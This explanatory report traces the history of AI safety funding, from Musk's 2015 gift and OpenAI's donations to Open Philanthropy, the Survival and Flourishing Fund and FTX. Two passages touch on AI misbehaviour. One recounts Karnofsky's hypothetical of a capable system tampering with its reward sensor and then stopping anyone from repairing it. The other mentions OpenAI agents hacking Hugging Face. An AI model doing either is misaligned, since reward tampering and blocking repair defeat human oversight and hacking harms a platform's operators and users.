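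Musk took part in the conference, and by 15 January he had promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", a view he said he shared.

Musk was probably worried about AI before the letter, since he had already endorsed *Superintelligence*, and CSER (2015) called him one of its advisers when it announced the gift. The letter and the conference probably convinced him that respected researchers would do the work if somebody paid for it. Bostrom said in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* that there had been much talk about AI and that Musk had "decided to actually do something about it".

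### The 2015 grant competition

The Future of Life Institute set aside $6 million of Musk's money for a first round of grants. In March 2015, it announced that about 300 teams had applied, requesting roughly $100 million in total (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Reviewers invited the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. At the start of July, the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, funding about one applicant in eight.

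The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy, run by Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom. The other 36 averaged about $150,000, usually for up to three years. They included:

- **Learning what people want.** Three projects, at Berkeley and Oxford among other places, tried to infer human preferences from behaviour. The researcher Owain Evans wanted to allow for the fact that people often choose badly, for example by procrastinating.
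- **Human oversight.** Paul Christiano proposed a system that would act as its human operator would have done if consulted, so that the operator need not approve every step.
- **Reliability.** Thomas Dietterich studied how an AI could notice that it was in a situation its designers had not foreseen, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Alex Aiken worked on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended.
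- **Law, economics and weapons.** Peter Asaro examined who is liable when an autonomous machine causes harm, Michael Webb how AI would affect the economy, and Heather Roff how people could keep meaningful control of AI-driven weapons.
- **Meetings and training.** Four smaller grants, about $450,000 in all, paid for conferences and courses.

The range of projects was deliberately broad, and several would fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) argued for supporting experts with different backgrounds because nobody could yet be confident which research would matter once AI became powerful.

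The breadth also helped attract academics who had never worked on the subject. Many could propose extensions of their existing research. A specialist in software verification or in reasoning under uncertainty, for example, did not have to adopt MIRI's theories about superintelligence. The open letter had made the subject more respectable, and the winners included the president of the main American association of AI researchers, Dietterich, and one of his predecessors, Manuela Veloso. The money also mattered. Francesca Rossi, who headed the main international AI conference and also won a grant, said the programme filled a gap left by other funders because it combined safety with several disciplines. According to Open Philanthropy, these were the first grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

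Some of the new activity may have been existing research relabelled as AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted only people who were explicitly working on AI safety, so a computer scientist who won a grant could add to its count without changing subject very much.

The competition also put some academics off. Reviewers advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and universities could take no more than 15 per cent for overheads. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that the long proposals were hardly worth writing for so little money, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason few of the funded projects concerned deep learning (the training of large neural networks), the method behind today's most capable AI systems.

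### Open Philanthropy's top-up

Open Philanthropy had named AI as a priority in March 2015 and followed the competition closely. One of its staff read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the chief executive of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In May Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After attending the final review meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to pay for every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

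The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's terms, which required his donation to go out in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project used some of the first year's $2 million but left the matching sums in the second and third years unspent, so the institute could not spend its full budget if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their projects over a longer period.

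Open Philanthropy was fairly sure that the competition would not have funded the additional projects without its grant, but thought some of them would have found money elsewhere. It considered the grant worthwhile anyway, partly because rejecting talented people might discourage them from working on AI safety again. It saw a larger risk that the research would prove useless, and regarded this as unavoidable in such a young field.

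It also disclosed close ties between donors and applicants. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its executive director shared a house with two research analysts at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy was then based. Another applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members. Such ties were hard to avoid in such a small field, but they make the funder's praise for the selection less independent than it might appear.

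### OpenAI's founding donations

Musk's gifts to OpenAI were much larger than his gift to the Future of Life Institute. In 2015 Altman texted him to ask for $30 million over five years, according to evidence described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. According to Deseret News (2026), the founders also wanted an open-source rival to Google, which was becoming dominant in AI.

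When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. OpenAI later said that the nonprofit had received about $130 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million, which was nearly 30 per cent of the donations and more than Altman had requested.

Reports differ on when Musk stopped giving. Deseret News dates the $38 million to 2015–2017, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* puts his last contribution four years before he sued in 2024, which would be 2020. Both could be roughly right if he gave most of the money early and smaller payments continued until 2020.

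In the lawsuit, Musk argued that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit and broke that promise by setting up a for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI replied that there had been no formal founding agreement and that it had spent his $38 million properly (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The questions included whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust (a legal duty to use his gifts for a particular purpose) and whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had violated it (Fortune, 2026).

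The court never decided whether OpenAI had misused the donations. After two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The trial did make public what Altman had asked for and what Musk had said he wanted in return.

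Only a small part of the $130 million belongs in a total for AI safety. Safe development was part of OpenAI's stated purpose, but most of its work was building AI, and it had only about one full-time safety researcher at the end of 2016. A donor in 2015 could reasonably have believed that having a careful nonprofit at the forefront of AI would make AI safer. But if donations to OpenAI were counted in full, Musk's would be larger than all the other AI safety funding of the period.

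### Did the 2015 gifts start the growth?

Spending on AI safety nearly doubled in 2015, but the Centre for Effective Altruism attributed most of the increase to MIRI's growth and to the first safety researchers at companies. On its assumed spending schedule the competition's winners added nothing that year, because money usually takes several months to pass through a university's administration. Applying the same schedule to the full $7 million in awards gives a rough idea of how much of the later growth they explain:

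| Year | Field's spending ($ million) | From the 2015 awards | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 0 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | about 2.6 | about 4.0 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 10.5 | about 2.2 | about 8.3 |

On these figures, the awards account for about four fifths of the growth in 2016 and none in 2015 or 2017. Their share in 2016 would be smaller if the centre left out some of the projects on law, jobs or weapons. The centre may also have assumed too long a delay, since the Future of Life Institute expected most projects to start by September 2015. If they had all started then and spent evenly over three years, they would have added about $0.8 million to the 2015 total, but the rest of the field would still have grown by $1.5 million that year.

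Funding was therefore already growing before Musk's money reached any laboratory. *Superintelligence* and the open letter had added to rising concern before he made his gift. The gift then paid for most of the next year's growth, especially in universities. Its announcement may have had an earlier effect that spending figures don't show, such as encouraging other donors or making researchers more willing to enter the field.

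The awards funded the field only temporarily. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned in early 2017 that the academic grants, including FHI's, would run out in 2018 and could leave a "funding cliff". By then, the Future of Life Institute had announced a second round, for which it had $4 million left from Musk's original gift.

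## How did Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, become the largest funder?

By 2016 Elon Musk was putting his time and money into OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private donor of similar size focused on the risks of AI. It could draw on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and some of its staff had been discussing AI risk for five years.

### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

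Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell to find the charities that help people most per dollar. Through GiveWell he met Moskovitz and Tuna, who wanted help giving their money away. Moskovitz credits Daniela Amodei, who later married Karnofsky and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, with luring him to San Francisco for the first meeting. Their joint project began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). It became Open Philanthropy in 2014, and Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* dates its formation as a separate organisation to June 2017. The word "open" referred partly to publishing its reasoning and partly, Moskovitz says, to considering any cause.

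AI came up early because GiveWell's readers kept asking about it. In 2011 GiveWell staff talked to MIRI and to its donor Jaan Tallinn, but Karnofsky remained unconvinced for several years. In a 2014 conversation that Dwarkesh Patel later read back to him, he said he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa but saw no such path for the far future. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he told Patel that more than half of the reason he changed his mind was that he had kept thinking about the subject, and that most of the rest was the progress of deep learning.

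In its first investigation, Open Philanthropy tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to arguments about AI risk. Staff interviewed three senior professors in 2014, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then paused to attend the Puerto Rico conference. The conference's open letter impressed them, though they weren't sure how many signatories were worried about losing control of AI. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if the signatories were worried, the problem should be taken seriously, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, that was also concerning, because the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. On this reasoning the letter could hardly have counted against the cause, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

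### The case for making AI a priority

Karnofsky set out the full argument in two posts in May 2016. It began with an estimate, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. AI would count as transformative if, for example, it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of human workers.

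He admitted that the evidence was thin. The best survey of AI researchers implied a 10 per cent chance that machines could do most human professions by 2024, going by the median answer, or by 2034, going by the mean, but he suspected that many had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers who were close friends of his. The three were not a representative sample, and outsiders could not check the reasoning because most of the conversations were not recorded.

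In the second post, for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project, Karnofsky assessed the cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he worried about misuse and catastrophic accidents. To illustrate an accident, he started with a system that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable system, acting outside a game, might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that records the reward and then stopping anyone from repairing it. Testing might not reveal the problem, because the system would need great skill and a lot of real-world data before it could find this strategy.

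Karnofsky did not think such accidents were likely overall. His argument depended on expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A one-in-ten chance that the work would matter within 20 years reduces its expected value by a factor of ten. He thought the stakes more than made up for this reduction, because they were so much higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had studied.

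The cause also looked neglected. Many companies and universities did AI research, but only a few organisations focused on the risks. Most of those had ties to effective altruism and little overlap with mainstream AI researchers.

His biggest doubt had long been tractability. He worried that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that work done in 2016 might have nothing to do with the methods that finally produced it. He changed his mind because the methods in use in 2016 were more likely to be relevant if the technology arrived within 20 years, and because his advisers had identified technical problems that seemed worth studying anyway. Donors could also pay to train more people in the subject, who would still be useful later even if their first projects led nowhere.

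Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was listening too much to its own circle. To test this, staff asked to talk to 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics of AI risk than they had expected. But the interviews were a weak test, because a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptics declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. Karnofsky also feared that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated media stories and premature regulation, and that the big AI laboratories might do all the useful safety work themselves.

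At first Open Philanthropy committed senior staff time more than money, since it saw few projects that were ready to fund.

### Berkeley and MIRI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended the first large grant, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Its research would include how machines could learn what people value by observing their behaviour. Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, including $1.5 million spread over ten years, but most of the total was committed. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money.

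Open Philanthropy funded the centre as part of its plan to build a field. It was studying how earlier philanthropists had created new academic subjects, and they had very often founded university centres. Staff also recorded a forecast to check their judgement against later. They gave a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over another five years.

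Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and worried that a larger sum would look like an endorsement. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, the main reason was one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

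Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still doubtful about MIRI. But Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a few great successes are supposed to make up for many failures, so a small but real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable justified the grant. By 2017 it had also made other AI grants, so the MIRI grant was less likely to look like a special endorsement.

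### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a broader deal, in which OpenAI could spend the money on anything and Karnofsky would join its board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems.

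Open Philanthropy said the grant was mainly about this partnership, not about giving OpenAI more money. It believed that the organisations leading AI research would largely determine whether safety work became respectable and well staffed, and that only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly among them. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risks.

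Open Philanthropy had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. Its view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates came largely from its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, so the advice was not independent. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding.

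Critics objected at once. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a close rival would put pressure on DeepMind to rush, whereas it could have taken its time over safety if it had a comfortable lead. OpenAI also published its research, which could help less careful groups catch up. And if neither lab was on the path to superintelligence, the grant had drawn money and Karnofsky's attention away from people working on the real problem. Readers replied that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also in the race, and that DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more than OpenAI to alarm governments in Asia.

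In a second post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) pointed out that $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had promised. He argued that OpenAI could hardly have needed the money, so it gained the endorsement of the leading safety funder instead. But OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations, and if that figure includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter. The grant would then have paid for a substantial part of OpenAI's early work, which makes Hoffman's endorsement theory less convincing but strengthens his first objection.

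Moskovitz has defended the grant to OpenAI by arguing that OpenAI already existed and, without the grant, would most likely have looked for investors and set up its for-profit arm sooner than it did in 2019. Its first donors might also have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI development slightly and doubted that it had sped it up. His defense addresses the claim that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but not the more modest criticism that OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms without the grant.

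Karnofsky made a different defence in his interview with Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the point was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

The seat's effect is unclear. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and was unsure how much more he could legally disclose. Neither man named a decision that the seat had changed. Karnofsky gave it up because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

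These events revived the dispute. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argued that OpenAI's neglect of safety had been predictable because companies rarely turn down enormous profits. He wanted everyone involved in the grant kept away from decisions about AI safety. One person replied that the board had come close to removing Altman for good, and that if it had succeeded, nobody would have called the influence underwhelming. Another thought the real mistake was giving up the board seat without trying to keep it.

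The grant probably had little effect on the overall pace of AI, given how much more Microsoft later invested in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's influence through the board seat depended on one person, whose family ties made it hard for him to stay. The seat might have been worth the price if that influence had lasted.

### From academic research to policy

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey, who then ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, divided the risks into two kinds: AI systems might not reliably do what people want, and governments and other powerful actors might react dangerously to advanced AI. The Berkeley and MIRI grants mainly addressed the first problem. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made its largest AI grant up to then, $55 million over five years, to address the second.

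The money founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that national security officials often equated technological superiority with security. A country can lead in AI and still suffer an accident or start an arms race. CSET would give officials technical analysis written by people with government experience. Its first head, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Toner was its director of strategy.

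Open Philanthropy feared that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and so encourage harmful regulation, a worry Karnofsky had expressed in 2016. Open Philanthropy's support also depended heavily on Matheny, and it said it would reconsider if he left.

By March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given more than $110 million to work on AI risks, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. About three quarters of that had gone to CSET and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET puts the August increase at $42 million and reports more than $100 million in funding from 2019 to 2025.

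Before its 2025 call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy had mostly given its largest grants to leaders whom its staff or advisers knew or could easily check. The 2025 call was open to anyone with a suitable idea. Open Philanthropy ran this competition itself, although Karnofsky had said in 2016 that it would not have joined Musk's grant competition if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose the winners.

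The grants became much larger in late 2025 and 2026:

| Year | Recipient | Grant ($ million) | Years covered | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | 5.6 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 2017 | MIRI | 3.75 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2019 | CSET | 55 | 5 | 11 |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | 12.0 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | CSET (August grant) | 38.9 | 3 | 13 |
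| 2025 | Redwood Research | 36 | not stated | – |
| 2026 | Redwood Research | over 70 | 2 | over 35 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 68 | 3 | 23 |
| 2026 | Resolution | 160 | not stated | – |

The grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, is the funder's largest ever for AI safety. It exceeds the total that Open Philanthropy gave to the field in its first four years. Epoch AI's grant is more than double what the organisation had received over the previous four years, and will help it roughly triple its capacity. Redwood's grant followed an earlier one of $36 million, which Smith dates to November 2025. Redwood had recently helped investigate how a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

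### How a grant gets approved

A staff member, called the grant investigator, takes charge of each proposal. The investigator talks to the applicants, examines their plans and budget, and asks outsiders about them. For CSET, for example, Open Philanthropy spoke confidentially to people in defence and intelligence about Matheny's reputation. If more senior colleagues approve the grant, the organisation recommends it to Good Ventures or another donor.

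Karnofsky (2016) said in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy's process deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. Good Ventures historically rejected almost none of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, according to a comment under *lukeprog's Quick takes*, although the relationship later changed. The donors had more say over how to divide the money between causes. Moskovitz described this as one of the few decisions that he, Tuna and the two heads of Open Philanthropy had always made together.

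Coefficient Giving shortened its grantmaking process in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the organisation removed other steps that had delayed decisions, especially for the strongest proposals. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. More than half of the grants above $20 million that the organisation has ever made for catastrophic risks date from the first eight or nine months of 2026.

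With faster approval, fewer people have a chance to notice a weak plan or a conflict of interest. But it also lets a small staff investigate more proposals, and Coefficient says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

Coefficient Giving has also begun to look for founders instead of waiting for them to apply. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people to start ambitious AI safety projects. It thinks that many potential founders currently work at the leading AI companies. One of its AI teams, set up in 2025, plans for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, while the others prepare for a wider range of dates.

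### A new name and more donors

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy tried to find enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and planned to work more with other donors afterwards. It brought this plan forward when Good Ventures narrowed the range of work it would support. In 2025 the organisation launched two new funds, and in November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the new name was meant to reflect its "growing multidonor orientation".

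Coefficient Giving reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount. That was about a fifth of its giving across all causes, and Coefficient has not said how much of it went to AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied the rest of the money, also wanted to give faster.

### Its share of the field

Coefficient provides more than half of the money on every count below, but its exact share depends on what the total includes:

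| Year and method | Coefficient ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, published grants | 63.6 | 111.2 | 57% |
| 2024, published grants, without company and government programmes | 63.6 | 88.3 | 72% |
| 2024, the same, with Coefficient's own total | 168 | 192.7 | 87% |
| 2025, with Coefficient's own total | 351 | 508 | 69% |
| 2026, expected | 1,000 | 1,852 | 54% |

The 87 per cent figure for Coefficient's share in 2024 is probably too high, because the total seems to undercount the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Counting about $27 million for that fund lowers the share to 81 per cent. Coefficient's share is expected to drop in 2026 because funding from others, above all the OpenAI Foundation, is growing faster. If the foundation gave nothing to safety, Coefficient's share that year would be 62 per cent.

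A rejection from Coefficient matters most to large organisations. All the other funders in Manifund's table gave about $157 million in 2025, so a group that needed $10 million a year would have had to win more than 6 per cent of that total. Someone who needs $50,000 has many more options, though some of these funders, such as BlueDot Impact, get much of their own money from Coefficient. Even a successful applicant may have to look elsewhere for part of its budget. Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's funding, and in 2017 it aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's.

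A rejection from Coefficient is also a poor guide to a proposal's quality. Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones, and it may reject some work because it falls outside what Good Ventures will support. Other donors may still read a rejection as a bad sign. Open Philanthropy once had a similar concern about how its decisions would be read, fearing that a large grant to MIRI would look like praise. Donors would do better to ask the applicant why Coefficient said no.

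Having several funders offers some protection, but they may be less independent of each other than they look. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists CSET and Coefficient among the research group's main supporters. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, so some of its support for FAR.AI may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

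## What did Jaan Tallinn, cryptocurrency donors and smaller funds add?

For several years the main alternative to Open Philanthropy was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019. Its giving grew from $2 million that year to about $35 million in 2025. In 2021 and 2022, two cryptocurrency fortunes seemed likely to provide much more, but one collapsed within a year. Most of the other private funds are newer and smaller, and each tries to reach projects or donors that the large funders miss.

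### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

Tallinn leaves most of the choosing to part-time evaluators, called recommenders. They use the S-process, a method that Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because the software shows how the grants would change if the donor trusted different people. A round has five steps:

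1. An organisation fills in a form, which also requests a "speculation grant". This is a quick payment that people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser can approve, usually followed by the money within a month. It also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.
2. The donors agree on four to twelve recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curves usually slope down, because an organisation's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its tenth.
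3. The recommenders meet, argue about the applicants and revise their curves.
4. The donor enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. The software then works out the grants.
5. The donor makes final adjustments and can reject any recommendation.

In a simplified example, a donor has $600,000 and lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $300,000 each. They score what each successive $100,000 would achieve at three applicants:

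| Applicant | Ana's scores (1st, 2nd, 3rd $100,000) | Ben's scores (1st, 2nd, 3rd $100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Policy group | 4, 1, 0 | 9, 8, 4 |
| Training course | 7, 5, 1 | 6, 2, 0 |

Ana and Ben take turns giving $100,000 to their best remaining option, allowing for what each applicant has already received from either of them. Ana starts with the laboratory (10) and Ben with the policy group (9). Ana then picks the training course (7), while Ben picks the policy group again (8). In the last round Ana returns to the laboratory (6) and Ben to the policy group (4). The policy group ends up with $300,000, the laboratory with $200,000 and the course with $100,000.

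The policy group gets the most money even though Ana rated it lowest. If the two had averaged their scores, each applicant would have received $200,000. The S-process lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that the others rate poorly. The donor can limit this by trusting Ben less. If Ana had $100,000 of Ben's budget, she would fund the training course again, and all three applicants would get $200,000. The real software uses smooth curves and smaller steps, and the donor's curves determine each recommender's budget.

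Individual enthusiasm made a large difference in 2025, when twelve recommenders worked in three groups. The three people in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, recommended $13.99 million. That was 41 per cent of the total, and the fund had expected only $2–4 million from them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). They recommended all but $46,000 of the $1.6 million for MIRI. The rest came from the Main Track, whose recommenders included MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

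The 2025 round also included a simulated recommender that averaged all the recommenders' curves. It directed $3.58 million, including most of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, a research group that many apparently liked but few put first.

Tallinn would pay $9.7 million of the 2025 money, more than a quarter, only if the recipients raised money from other donors, at rates that varied by recipient. Applicants who accepted such a "matching pledge" got a better evaluation from the software, because the fund counted the outside money they would have to raise. MIRI took $1.39 million of its award in this form. The fund wanted recipients to depend less on Tallinn, and it also published a list of further funding opportunities that he had not paid for.

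### Strain on the process

A round takes six to eight months, and recommenders now receive more applications than they have time to assess. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that he and his fellow recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider in 2026, even after a first filter. The fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours' work, which would allow about nine minutes per application if they held no meetings. Mowshowitz has served four times and worked more than 30 hours each time, sometimes several times as many, but he still found it impossible to keep track of so many applicants.

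Another 2026 recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender guessed that the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Nobody can measure this directly, but it is a fairly mild criticism of which grants were chosen. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive overall.

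### What the fund has given

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total for every round up to 2024. The fund's homepage has separate yearly totals, which the Longterm Wiki copied in February 2026. The two sets of figures mostly agree:

| Year | Sum of announced rounds ($ million) | Homepage total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 5 |
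| 2021 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 33 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 41 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 35 |

The 2023 totals differ because one of that year's announcements included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also financed. Without that money, the rounds add up to about $33 million, the same as the homepage total.

The 2024 gap of $17 million is harder to explain. The rounds that year included $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices in AI chips that could verify or limit how people use the chips. The fund set up a committee the same year to make grants without waiting for applications. The committee's grants would not appear in the rounds and may account for part of the gap.

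Dustin Moskovitz gave $29 million of the roughly $63 million in the main round of 2026. If Tallinn provided the other $34 million, he gave about as much as in 2025, and almost all of the growth came from Moskovitz.

Some of these grants have little to do with AI. The 2025 list included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and support for work on feeding people after a global disaster. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million planned for each.

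### Vitalik Buterin's gift

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the largest single gift in the field's early history. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that started as a joke. They were worth $665 million on paper when the institute received them, about 200 times what the field had spent in 2015.

The paper value was the number of tokens multiplied by their market price. Nobody could sell that many tokens at that price, because a large sale of a thinly traded currency drives the price down. If the institute got half of the paper value, it would have received about $330 million, enough to spend $33 million a year for ten years, which would still have made it one of the field's largest funders.

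The institute's grants for AI safety have been much smaller than that, perhaps $5 million in 2024. It has funded fellowships, named after Buterin, for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who study existential risks from AI, and has contributed to SFF's rounds. It also spends money on its own policy work and campaigning. The gift seems to have added much less to each year's research funding than its size suggests.

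### The FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million across several causes in its first year. It had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and about $32 million by August. By comparison, SFF distributed $18 million across all its causes that year.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. Some of its grant recipients had hired people or made plans expecting money that never came. Others had received their money but might have to give it back.

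When a company goes bankrupt, US law lets its administrators try to recover certain earlier payments so that creditors can share the money. Many grants made after 11 August 2022, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy, had to be returned. Older grants could also be at risk, because administrators can seek payments made up to two years before a filing if the company received nothing of similar value in return, as with a gift. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

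A recipient could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries. Recipients unsure whether FTX's administrators would claim the money back had good reason to leave their grants unspent, so the collapse probably also delayed work the Future Fund had already paid for.

Other donors filled part of the gap. SFF's announced rounds, including Lightspeed's grants, rose by $24 million in 2023, three quarters of the $32 million that the Future Fund had given to AI safety. But some of SFF's money went to other causes, and the Future Fund had made its grants in only six months. Four grantmakers that started in 2023, including Lightspeed and Manifund's regranting programme, expected to give $8.5–9.7 million that year. More than half of that was Lightspeed's planned $5 million, which came largely from Tallinn.

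Open Philanthropy had enough money to fill the gap by itself, but it was short of staff. In September 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety. Around the same time, funders of alignment research began to report that they had more good projects than money, after years of saying the opposite.

Before the collapse, people in effective altruism had counted on several hundred million dollars a year from FTX across all their causes. No other donor came close to replacing that in 2023.

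### Funds for neglected projects and donors

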